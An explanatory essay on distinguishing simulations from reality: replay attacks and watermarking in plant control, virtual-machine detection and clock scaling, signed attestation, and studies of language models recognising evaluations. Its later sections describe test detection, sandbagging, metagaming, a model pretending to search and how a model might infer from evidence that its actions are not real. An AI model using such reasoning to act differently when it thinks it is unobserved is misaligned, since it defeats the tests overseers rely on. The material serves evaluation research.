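The recording passes for live data because the controller is predictable. An operator could expose it by doing something that nobody did on the recorded day, such as closing a valve halfway and watching for a drop in the flow. But few people would disturb a plant that seems to be running well, and the operator would have to repeat the test regularly in case a recording had started since the last test.

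### A secret signal in the commands

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed watermarking, in which the controller adds a random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. The signal is small enough to leave on all the time. A recording contains the response to an old signal, which is unrelated to the current one. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) allows the attacker to know the signal's statistics, such as its average strength, as long as only the controller has the actual values. The headset wearer who asks for a random number of fingers relies on the same principle.

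Suppose the signal is a fresh random number at each step, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. In a live plant, after subtracting the effect of the ordinary commands,

reading = signal + noise

where the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The signal is only half as strong as the noise, so an operator would not notice it on a chart. The controller looks for it by multiplying each reading by the signal it sent:

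signal × reading = signal² + signal × noise

If the feed is live, the reading is the controller's signal plus noise, so multiplying the reading by the signal gives the signal squared plus the signal times the noise. The squared signal averages 0.5² = 0.25. The noise is unrelated to the signal, so the second term averages zero and the whole product averages 0.25. If the feed is a recording, the reading is an old signal plus old noise, both unrelated to the signal the controller has just sent, so the product averages zero.

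A single product varies too much to show whether a reading is live or recorded. A recorded reading has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so its product with the new signal has a variance of 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125 and a standard deviation of about 0.56. Averaging divides this standard deviation by the square root of the number of readings, so the average of 45 readings has a standard deviation, or standard error, of 0.56 / √45, or about 0.083. The expected averages, 0.25 for a live plant and 0 for a recording, are then about three standard errors apart.

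A simple rule is to answer "live" if the average is above 0.125, halfway between the two. With 45 readings, this rule labels a recording as live about 7 per cent of the time and a live plant as a recording about 9 per cent of the time. With about 230 readings, which take less than four minutes at one a second, both error rates fall to roughly one in a thousand or less.

A stronger signal shortens the test but disturbs the plant more. If the signal has standard deviation s, separating the two averages by three standard errors takes 9 × (1 + s²) / s² readings.

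| Standard deviation of the signal | Readings needed | Increase in the spread of a live plant's readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 153 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 12% |
| 1 | 18 | 41% |

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, treat the choice of watermark signal as a trade-off between detecting a replay and controlling the plant well. Their method also works if the operator does not know the plant's parameters at first, because it estimates them while the plant is running. These estimates are useful only if the feed is genuine while the controller is learning.

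The operator does not know when a recording might start, so a test on one fixed batch of readings is not enough. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* uses a running total, known as CUSUM. For the example above, the controller could add 0.125 minus the product at each step and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. The total tends to drift down in a live plant and up during a recording. An alarm set at 6 will typically sound roughly 40 readings after the recording starts. Raising the alarm level to 12 about doubles that delay but makes false alarms more than a hundred times rarer.

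Real plants respond more slowly than the example. A tank fills for minutes after a valve opens, so its level depends on many past values of the signal. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore use a model of the plant to calculate how the signal alone would have affected the readings, and multiply the actual readings by that prediction. They skip moments when the predicted effect is too small to be useful. In some designs they also drop commands at random, which adds a second secret pattern to the readings. In their simulations, this could detect fakes better than the added signal alone.

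A correlation test can also help to distinguish a breakdown from a deception. A worn pump may give readings far enough from the prediction to set off an ordinary fault detector, but its readings still respond to the watermark signal. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that engineers can precisely calculate the detection performance and how much the watermark degrades control in linear plants, where the response is proportional to the command, but that an exact evaluation is much more complex for other plants.

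If the readings do not respond to the signal, the operator knows that something is wrong with the connection between commands and readings, but not where. The commands may not have reached the plant, or they may have reached it while somebody replaced the readings on the way back. In the second case, every button the operator presses has a real effect that the screen does not show, so an operator who concludes that this is an exercise and starts trying out buttons could do real damage.

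### A simulator that receives the commands

Watermarking also works against many simulations. Weerakkody and colleagues consider an attacker who runs a virtual copy of the plant with its own random signals, and prove that the correlation still averages zero if the false readings are independent of the operator's signal. *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) considers a feed that replaces the true readings with simulated ones that obey the plant's dynamics. Such readings are hard to recognize as false by inspection, but they do not respond to the watermark. Over unlimited time, a feed of the type modelled there can pass the tests only if the average power of its false component falls to zero.

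These simulations behave like recordings because the operator's actions don't affect them. Weerakkody and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the commands. But a training simulator has to receive the commands, since trainees would learn nothing from a panel that didn't respond to them. If it also models the plant exactly, its readings respond to the watermark as the plant's would.

Control theorists study a related problem under the name of covert attacks. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, defines these as attacks in which an adversary who knows the plant's dynamics interferes with both the commands and the readings. The adversary disturbs the plant, calculates what the disturbance does to the readings, and removes that effect before the operator sees it. For a linear plant, where the effects of separate inputs simply add up, the operator receives

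response to the commands + response to the disturbance − calculated response to the disturbance + noise

With an exact model, the two middle terms cancel, leaving only the response to the operator's own commands plus the usual noise. The watermark is one of those commands, so the product of signal and reading averages 0.25 whether or not an attack is under way. The review describes covert attacks as hard to detect because their effects do not reach the detector.

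A complete simulator puts the operator in the same position as a covert attack does, except that the commands no longer reach the real plant. In the worked example, the simulator would add fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the signal and return the sum. The products would have the same average and spread as in the plant. Every other statistic of the record would match too, so the total variation distance is zero and no test of the record does better than chance, however strong the signal.

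This result holds only if the simulator receives every command, including the watermark, and answers without extra delay. It must also reproduce both the plant's average behaviour and its noise, and cover every reading that the operator can obtain. If it takes over from a live plant in the middle of a shift, it must start from the plant's current state, or the readings will jump at the changeover. A practice simulator that an operator enters at the start of a session can start from any plausible state.

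### Detecting an interactive simulation

An operator can detect a simulator through an error in its model. If the simulator in the worked example responds to the signal 10 per cent too weakly, the product averages 0.225 instead of 0.25, and the operator needs about 5,000 readings to separate these averages by three standard errors. If the response is only 1 per cent too weak, the operator needs about 540,000. At one reading a second, the same test takes 45 seconds to detect a recording, nearly an hour and a half to detect the simulator with the 10 per cent error, and more than six days to detect the one with the 1 per cent error.

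The operator also has to know the real plant at least this accurately. Pumps wear out and pipes clog, so a response that is 1 per cent weaker than last month's could easily come from the real plant. The operator can therefore detect a simulator by its error only if that error is larger than the operator's uncertainty about the plant. The covert attack review describes work on adversaries who have only an approximate model, but that work measures how much damage they could do and does not consider whether anyone would detect them.

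The review describes a second kind of watermark, which relies on a secret transformation. Equipment at the sensor applies it to each reading, and equipment in the control room reverses it. Someone who alters the reading in between without knowing the transformation will leave errors in the result. Weerakkody and colleagues suggest encrypting the measurements so that an attacker cannot read them, and note that attackers may also be unable to read encrypted commands. Signed messages use a related idea to prove where data came from. None of these methods protects an operator if the people who built the simulator also hold the keys.

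An operator can detect even an exact simulation by using a sensor outside the feed. Suppose somebody clamps a second flow meter onto the waterworks' real pipe and connects it to the operator by a separate line. If the commands are going to a simulator, the second meter will not respond to the watermark. The operator can apply the correlation test to this meter's readings, and 45 readings are enough for a fairly reliable answer at the signal and noise strengths used above.

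The same test would miss a covert attack, because the commands do reach the pipe and both meters respond to them. The operator would have to compare the two meters' readings. If the regular meter reads 40 litres a second and the new one reads 55, something is wrong with one of them or somebody is hiding a disturbance. The officers at NORAD made this kind of comparison when they checked a display full of missiles against radars that had detected none. The comparison works only while the second line is separate.

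## Programs running in virtual machines

Everything a program receives from the world or sends to it passes through the computer it runs on, and that computer may be an imitation. A virtual machine is a computer that software imitates on a real one, including its processor, memory, disk and network card. Engineers call this software a monitor or hypervisor. The guests are the operating system and programs that run inside the virtual machine. An operating system written for a physical computer can usually run in a virtual machine without changes.

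### What the imitation has to get right

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out three conditions a monitor must meet. Adams and Agesen, in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization*, summarize them as fidelity, performance and safety. Fidelity, which Popek and Goldberg called equivalence, means a program behaves exactly as it would on the bare hardware, except for timing and the resources available. Performance means the real processor runs most of the guest's instructions directly. Safety means the monitor keeps control of the machine's memory, devices and other resources.

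The exceptions to equivalence exist because the monitor takes up memory and sometimes has to intervene, which takes time. The memory exception is the less important one. Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*, give the example of a computer with 32 megabytes that hosts a virtual machine with 8. The virtual machine behaves like a real computer with 8 megabytes, so a program that had no reason to expect 32 can't tell from the amount of memory that it is in a virtual machine. The timing exception matters more because two environments are indistinguishable only if their delays also match. A virtual machine can therefore meet Popek and Goldberg's requirements and still be distinguishable from a real one.

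An operating system normally runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can change settings that affect the whole machine, such as which memory each program may use. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they can't. A guest operating system running in the real privileged mode would control the real machine and every other guest on it, so the monitor runs the guest in user mode and keeps a separate set of settings for it. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the standard method, trap-and-emulate. When the guest attempts a privileged instruction, the processor stops the guest and passes control to the monitor (the trap). The monitor then emulates the instruction by applying its effect to the guest's settings, and lets the guest continue.

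This works only if the processor traps whenever a guest runs an instruction that reads or changes privileged state. Popek and Goldberg proved that engineers can build a monitor for any conventional computer of the period on which every such instruction traps in user mode. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a note by a teacher of operating systems, shortens this to the rule that all sensitive operations must be privileged. Reads must trap too, because otherwise the guest would get the real machine's settings instead of its own.

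Two instructions on x86 processors, the family long used in most PCs, show the difference. Both affect interrupts, the signals that a disk, keyboard or timer sends to make the processor pause its current work and respond. An operating system often turns interrupts off briefly while it updates data that an interruption could corrupt, such as its list of running programs. It can save the current settings, turn interrupts off with the CLI instruction, and restore the saved settings afterwards with POPF.

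CLI satisfies the rule. When a guest runs it in user mode with the usual settings, the processor traps to the monitor instead of executing it. The monitor records that this guest's interrupts are off, holds back any that arrive for it, and resumes the guest at the next instruction. The real interrupts stay on because the monitor and the other guests need them. The guest gets the same result as on a bare machine, slightly later.

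POPF breaks the rule because, as Adams and Agesen explain, in user mode it leaves the interrupt setting unchanged and does not trap, so the monitor never runs. The monitor's record still shows the guest's interrupts as off, and it keeps holding them back. The guest soon stops responding to its keyboard and disk, although the same code works on a bare machine.

Robin and Irvine checked about 250 instructions of Intel's Pentium processors and found 17 that break the rule. Monitors for the Pentium were still possible, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adams and Agesen describe a monitor that translates the guest's operating system in small pieces just before running them. It copies most instructions unchanged and replaces the troublesome ones with code that acts on the guest's own settings. It translated about 260,000 pieces while starting up and shutting down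 one version of Windows. Intel and AMD later added processor features that let monitors use traps instead.

Popek and Goldberg's proof proceeds one instruction at a time. Each instruction has the same effect on the real and virtual machines, either because it is harmless and the same kind of processor runs it directly, or because it is trapped and the monitor reproduces its effect. If the two machines match before an instruction, they therefore match after it, and so they match after any finite sequence of instructions. The waterworks argument has the same form, but uses matching probabilities at each step instead of matching states.

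### Why virtual machines still differ from real ones

In 2007 Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that people were confusing two goals. A compatible virtual machine monitor runs software correctly, while a transparent one can't be told apart from physical hardware, even by a determined adversary running inside it. Companies aim for compatibility because that is what customers pay for, and they leave many differences that ordinary programs never encounter. Some of these are logical differences, where the virtual hardware gives different answers from the physical hardware. Engineers could probably remove most of them with enough work, although imitating every new device would be an enormous and never-ending job.

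Differences in timing and resources are harder to remove with more engineering. The monitor uses some processor time and memory, and operations that involve it often take longer. Other operations become faster because fast memory replaces a slow device. A faster computer would therefore not restore the correct relative timing of operations. Correcting the timing gives the monitor more work, which takes more time. Garfinkel and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies that made monitors, concluded that full transparency was infeasible and impractical. Their survey of the differences and what it would take to remove them is better evidence that full transparency is impractical than that it is infeasible.

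*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (Guri, 2025) later proved that a perfect hypervisor cannot exist. Guri defines a perfect hypervisor as one that reproduces every observable result and adds no delay. By this definition, no program inside could detect it, because any test would receive the same data as on the bare machine.

Guri then shows that no finite machine can run a perfect hypervisor. Suppose a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory has one. Its guest can start a second copy of the hypervisor, because it could do so on the real machine, and the second copy's guest can start a third. If each copy needs at least 100 megabytes, 640 copies fill the memory. The next copy either fails to start or starts only because the hypervisor spends extra time hiding the shortage, and neither should happen under a perfect hypervisor.

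The proof applies to a machine that imitates itself, with time measured in ticks of the real machine's clock. Someone who wants to deceive a program can use a bigger computer than the one being imitated. A host with 128 gigabytes of memory can give a guest a full 64, and a faster processor can make up for some of the delays. The guest also reads whatever clock the host provides instead of counting the host's ticks.

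### Clocks under the simulator's control

A monitor often shares one processor among several guests, so each guest runs for a while, stops, and runs again. Amsden (2010), in *Timekeeping Virtualization for X86-Based Architectures*, notes that the guest's processor doesn't control this schedule. A guest computes nothing while it is stopped, so it can detect the gap afterwards only by reading a clock that kept running.

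Monitors adjust their guests' clocks for ordinary reasons. Linux kernel documentation's *Clocks and Timers* describes how this works in Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. The guest reads a counter in the processor and calculates

time = counter × scale + offset

where the scale and offset come from the hypervisor. The result advances by ten million units a second. If the counter runs at 2.5 billion ticks a second, the scale has to be 0.004. Suppose an administrator moves the running guest to another computer, whose counter runs at 2 billion. The hypervisor then changes the scale to 0.005 and adjusts the offset, and the guest's clock continues at the same rate. With the same two numbers, a hypervisor could also mislead. If it set the scale on the first computer to 0.002, each second on the guest's clock would last two real seconds.

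In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues slow a guest's time to test software on networks faster than any that exist. If they slow it by a factor of ten, ten real seconds pass during each guest second, and a link that carries one gigabit a second appears to carry ten.

Slowing the guest's clock can hide the delays that a monitor causes, but only if the monitor slows every operation by the same factor. Suppose an operation takes one microsecond on a bare machine and ten in a virtual one. If the guest's clock runs at a tenth of its normal rate, the operation appears to take one microsecond. But operations that do not involve the monitor now appear to take a tenth of their normal time.

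Garfinkel and colleagues therefore argue that an altered clock must agree with every other source of time the guest has, including anything that takes a predictable time. To ensure this, a simulator has to work out how long each step would have taken on the real hardware. They estimate that this takes about 25,000 times the normal running time, compared with about ten times for a simulator that gets only the logic right.

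At a slowdown of 25,000 times, one guest second takes nearly seven hours, and a guest day takes 68 years. A program cut off from the outside would not detect the slowdown, because its clock and its computations would slow down together. To a program with a live connection, the outside world would appear to run far too fast, since messages sent a minute apart would arrive 2.4 milliseconds apart on its clock. Garfinkel and colleagues consider this kind of simulation a dead end for any system with a network connection. A simulator could avoid the problem by simulating the network too, or by storing real messages and delivering them slowly.

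Normal timing is weak evidence that a program is running on a real machine if whoever runs the simulation may control every clock the program can read. Abnormal timing is stronger evidence, but only that a virtual machine monitor is present.

### Virtual machines that do real work

A program that detects it is running in a virtual machine cannot tell from that alone whether its actions are simulated. Guri notes that virtualization underpins much of modern computing. In 2007, Garfinkel and colleagues observed that it was already spreading through company data centres, and predicted that malicious software that avoided virtual machines would soon miss many valuable targets. Robin and Irvine list testing untrusted programs among the uses of virtual machines, along with running old software after an upgrade. *Bao-Enclave* (2022) describes systems that put their most security-sensitive functions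 in separate virtual machines. A program may therefore be in a virtual machine because it is untrusted or because its work needs special protection.

Suppose the waterworks' control program runs in a virtual machine on a rented server and sends the command "close valve 4". The guest operating system passes the message to its virtual network card. Robin and Irvine require a monitor to trap every input or output instruction, so the message goes to the monitor. An ordinary monitor forwards it to the real network card, and the valve closes. A different monitor could discard the message and report it as sent. The program would do the same thing in both cases, and no examination of its virtual processor would show what the monitor did with the message.

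Real and simulated actions can both occur with or without a virtual machine:

| Where the control program runs | The command reaches the valve | The command stops inside |
|---|---|---|
| In a virtual machine | A rented server connected to the waterworks | A test with a simulated valve |
| On a physical computer of its own | A computer in the control room | The same computer with its cable plugged into a training simulator |

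The more real work is done in virtual machines, the less a program learns by finding a virtual machine monitor. Suppose that one run in ten is a test with no outside effects, and that all tests and 80 per cent of real runs use virtual machines. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so finding a monitor raises the probability of a test from 10 to about 12 per cent. If only 1 per cent of real runs used virtual machines, the ratio would be 100 and the probability would rise to about 92 per cent. An agent that learned about computers when virtual machines were rare could therefore be badly overconfident that its actions have no consequences.

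### Signatures the simulator cannot forge

An agent can get better evidence from a message that the simulator cannot produce, such as one with a digital signature, which is a number that a device calculates from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one without the private key would take an impossibly long search, as would finding the key behind the simulated jitter on the waterworks' gauges.

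Attestation is the use of such a signature to vouch for a device. The maker puts a private key into a chip, and the chip signs statements about the device, such as a reading it has taken or a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Customers often use attestation to check that a distant server is running the software they expect. An agent could use it in a similar way to check a flow meter:

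1. The agent picks a long random number and sends it to the meter with a request for a reading.
2. The chip in the meter signs the number and the reading together.
3. The agent checks the signature with the meter's public key, and checks that the number is the one it sent.

A recording fails this test because it contains an old number, and a simulated meter fails because it lacks the private key. A valid reply shows that something with access to that key signed the reading after the agent picked the number. But the agent needs the right public key and must do the check correctly. A monitor that can write to a guest's memory can replace the public key with one of its own, or change the result of the check from "invalid" to "valid". Some processors can make this tampering much harder by encrypting the guest's memory.

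### Genuine messages in, no commands out

Even if nobody tampers with the check, a simulator can forward signatures that it cannot forge. It can pass the agent's random number to the real flow meter, return the signed reading, and discard every command the agent sends to the valve. The agent then gets a genuine, current reading from a real pipe that it cannot affect, so authentic observations do not prove that an agent's actions are real. Stuxnet did the opposite, giving operators false readings from real machines.

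The certificates that websites use to prove their identity have the same limit. They show which server a message came from, but not what happens to commands the agent sends elsewhere. A model can also misread a certificate, as one did in a case described later.

A valid reply is still some evidence that the environment is real if some simulators have no live connection and so cannot get one. If every simulator forwards genuine replies, a valid reply is not evidence either way.

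Forwarding works best for things that the agent cannot influence, such as news, share prices or the weather. If the agent orders the valve shut and the simulator discards the order, the real meter behind the valve will still show 40 litres a second. The simulator cannot forge the meter's signature on a reading of zero, so it has to pass on either a reading that contradicts the order or nothing. Either would give the agent reason to suspect a simulation, although real valves also jam and real connections also fail.

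A signed receipt from the valve's controller would be better evidence than a signed weather report, because its content depends on what the agent did. The controller would use its own key to sign each command it receives, together with the agent's random number. A simulator without the key could get this receipt only by delivering the command to something that has the key.

But the receipt shows only that the command reached a controller with a genuine key, and that controller could be on a test bench with no pipe attached. The agent needs a signed reading from a meter further down the pipe as evidence that the water has stopped. The signature would cover the measurement but not the meter's location, so the agent would still have to trust someone's claim that the meter was on the right pipe.

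## Language models asked to tell tests from real use

A language model takes in text and returns text, some of which may be commands to other programs. Before releasing a model, its developer tests it with invented users, files and tools. Developers call this "evaluation" and call running the model for real users "deployment". Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart, which it has to do mainly from the text it receives.

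Developers use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so they need it to behave in tests as it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which recognizing a test could spoil the result. A model might behave better than usual because someone is watching, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). It might also behave worse than usual because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

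A model can recognize a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how readily 25 models complied when they believed they were observed and when they did not. Only five showed a gap above 1 per cent. It also cites work in which models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered its internal signals of being tested. The effect of recognizing a test therefore seems to vary a lot between models, and a developer cannot assume that a new model is unaffected.

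### Models as judges of transcripts

In 2025, Joe Needham and co-authors made the first systematic measurement. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Li and colleagues report these results as AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked on a task with tools.

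EvalDetectBench, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, repeats this measurement with newer material. It has 413 transcripts from evaluation and 333 from deployment. Twelve models act as judges, answering up to five closed questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live service. A judge's score for a transcript is the share of its answers that indicate evaluation.

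The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. An AUROC measures how well a judge ranks pairs of transcripts, but a model at work sees only one conversation. If the scores for test and real transcripts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 would mean about 69 per cent correct verdicts on single transcripts, and 0.89 about 81 per cent. This rough conversion also assumes equal numbers of test and real transcripts, as in the waterworks coin toss.

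The mix of transcripts makes the task slightly easier than it should be. About 76 per cent of the evaluation transcripts are plain chats, compared with 56 per cent of the deployment ones. A rule that ignored the content and ranked every chat as more test-like than every task with tools would get an AUROC of about 0.60. The judges had no information about this imbalance, but a judge that tended to rate chats as more test-like would score higher because of it.

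The wording of the questions also affects the result. Needham's team used the same five questions for every model. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination for each judge. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 for some judges and not at all for others, so a low score may come from questions that don't suit the judge.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that cannot answer a direct question is unlikely to work out the answer on its own. That is reasonable, but better questions might produce higher figures. The bound also depends on the judges answering honestly, which nobody has checked. And a model in the middle of a task may be able to learn more than a judge reading a finished record, because it can choose its next action to test its surroundings.

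### Judges that respond to the writer

A judge's rating may also depend on which model wrote the replies in a transcript. To measure this, Li and colleagues had each of six models judge real conversations written by each of six models, with about 50 transcripts per pairing. Every judge rated the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. On the scale from 0 to 1, these conversations scored 0.155 lower on average than those written by the other models.

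Differences between writers accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in scores, differences between judges for 27 per cent, particular pairings of judge and writer for 3 per cent, and everything else for 58 per cent. All these conversations came from real use, so ideally the writers' share would be zero.

In the product formula for histories, the agent's factors are equal only if the same agent acts in both environments. When different models wrote the test and real transcripts, these factors differ too. A judge can then separate the two sets partly by recognizing which model wrote them, so its AUROC overstates or understates how well it recognizes tests. Real transcripts mostly from Claude would be easier to separate from tests than real transcripts from GPT models.

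Users of Claude might ask for different things, so Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original replies, the Claude conversations scored 0.57 and the others between 0.68 and 0.72. When each judge instead wrote its own reply to the same message, the Claude users' requests scored highest, at 0.49, and the others between 0.39 and 0.43. The style of the original replies had therefore affected the scores more than the nature of the requests had.

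When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation with new ones written by the judge, the original writer still accounted for 8.4 to 11.3 per cent of the variance. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family of models. Where a developer has none, Li and colleagues adjust the scores of each group of transcripts slightly towards a common scale. In the six judges for which they could check this, the adjustment raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, so the unadjusted range of 0.76 to 0.89 probably understates those judges' ability.

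### Models told that they were deployed

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell models that they were in real use. They then asked the models whether the interaction was an evaluation or real use. The models still answered "evaluation" between 15 and 55 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the text. With an empty system prompt, they gave that answer about as often or more often.

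In three pairs of models, the version that reasons at length before responding answered "evaluation" more often than the ordinary version, even though both had been told that they were helping a real user. The difference ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points.

The models that answered "evaluation" were right, because the whole experiment was a test. The statement in the system prompt was weak evidence, since the testers controlled the prompt. But the experiment included no real users, so it cannot show whether the models recognized the test or tend to answer "evaluation" regardless. A model that gave this answer 40 per cent of the time in both tests and real use would not be telling them apart. Baek and colleagues call the result innate evaluation awareness, a stronger claim than this part of their evidence supports.

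Baek and colleagues point out that many of the models that misbehave when told they are unmonitored suspect a test all along. They suggest that these models may be producing the behaviour they think researchers are looking for, rather than revealing bad intentions that they hide whenever they think someone is watching, which is a common explanation.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for the distinction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it reads a text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), using six models whose internal workings can be inspected. They wrote 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the activations for each prompt. They averaged the differences between the paired activations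 to find a direction in the space of activations. They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

At the best layer of each model, this score separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. When the models answered the benchmark's questions, another model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs. The internal score was a poor predictor of which answers would contain such signs, with correlations below 0.19 in every model.

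The figure of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it comes from the best of many layers, and some layers scored worse than guessing. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in subject and form, so part of the separation may have nothing to do with testing. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluation" side, the models tended to mention being tested more often, which suggests the direction has some connection with the idea of a test.

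A model may not be able to use a signal that researchers can read from outside. The main lesson for developers is that a model's not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

### Making tests more like real use

If developers cannot persuade a model that it is in real use, they can try to remove the differences between tests and real use that make it suspicious. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did this for coding work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They collected records of institute staff using an AI coding assistant, had a model summarize the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulated workplace, where another model played the user and made up the tools' responses.

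The tested models then read a real and a simulated record side by side and had to say which was the evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. The comparison has the flaw that Li and colleagues describe, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real records, while each tested model wrote its own simulated ones. This could have made the task easier or harder.

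The same simulated workplace was also used for sabotage tests, in which the model had to help with AI safety research and had opportunities to undermine it. Judges reliably told records of these tests from real ones, often because the situations were more sensitive than ordinary work. A better simulator would not help much. Even if its responses were flawless, a model could suspect a test because it expects most requests of this kind to be tests. Souly and colleagues note that this matters less if the same requests come up in real use, because the model would then be just as suspicious there.

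They also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 per cent without and 36.3 per cent with. In many of these cases, the model mentioned the possibility in passing and then carried on as if the work were real.

### Replaying real conversations

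OpenAI has a method that starts from real conversations instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in July, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
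3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs, and use the rate as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The new model receives a real person's words and a real history. Only its last reply reaches no one, since the user left that conversation long ago.

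To check whether models could tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three. They used three measures. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 read each record and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Another looked for reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee the model, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

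| Measure | Real use | Ordinary tests | Simulated deployment, if within a factor of 2.6 of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 2.1–14% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007–0.05% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% | 0.05–0.31% |

The last column follows from the finding that all three rates in the simulation stayed within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Suppose the classifier labelled 14 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real ones, a difference of under 9 percentage points. By the formula for the best success rate, a judge using this label to tell simulated conversations from real ones would be right at most about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for ordinary tests.

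Even a "test" label this reliable would usually be wrong if tests were rare. An ordinary test is about 18 times as likely as a real conversation to get the label. If one conversation in ten were a test, a conversation with the label would have about a 67 per cent chance of being a test. If one in a thousand were, the chance would be less than 2 per cent.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. When a developer uses the method before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and traces of that model could make the conversation look odd to the new one. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use after release. The small difference is reassuring, but counting only stated awareness can miss a lot, as the experiments on activations showed.

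A model can also behave differently in a simulation without showing any sign that it has recognized the simulation. Williams and colleagues used the same set of simulated conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and fewer to changes in what users asked. Overall, their forecasts still got the direction of change right 84 per cent of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models.

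### Why tools are the hard part

In a plain chat, the next reply depends on the conversation so far, and the developer has a copy of that. A model that uses tools also depends on things outside the conversation. Suppose a model at a waterworks orders valve 4 shut and later asks for the tank level. The correct reading depends on the valve, the pumps and how much water the town has used since. If the new model closes a different valve from the one the old model closed, the recording doesn't show what the tank level would be.

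A long coding task can involve hundreds of calls that may each read or change files, databases or remote services. Williams and colleagues say that reconstructing all of this exactly can be practically impossible. Connecting the untested model to the live systems would return perfect answers to its calls, but the model could then leak data or damage something while it is being tested for that behavior.

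Their compromise is to have another language model make up the tools' responses, with four kinds of help:

- a record of the original session, from which it can reuse the answers to identical requests
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which it can actually run harmless commands
- a collection of past requests and responses from other sessions
- permission to read from network services, but not to change anything on them

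The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it was made with all four kinds, which is no better than guessing.

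One judge, which could not probe, failed after OpenAI had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge's instructions. This does not show that the sessions were indistinguishable. Williams and colleagues say the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. The simulator then has to invent more and has more opportunities to contradict itself.

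### The newest models

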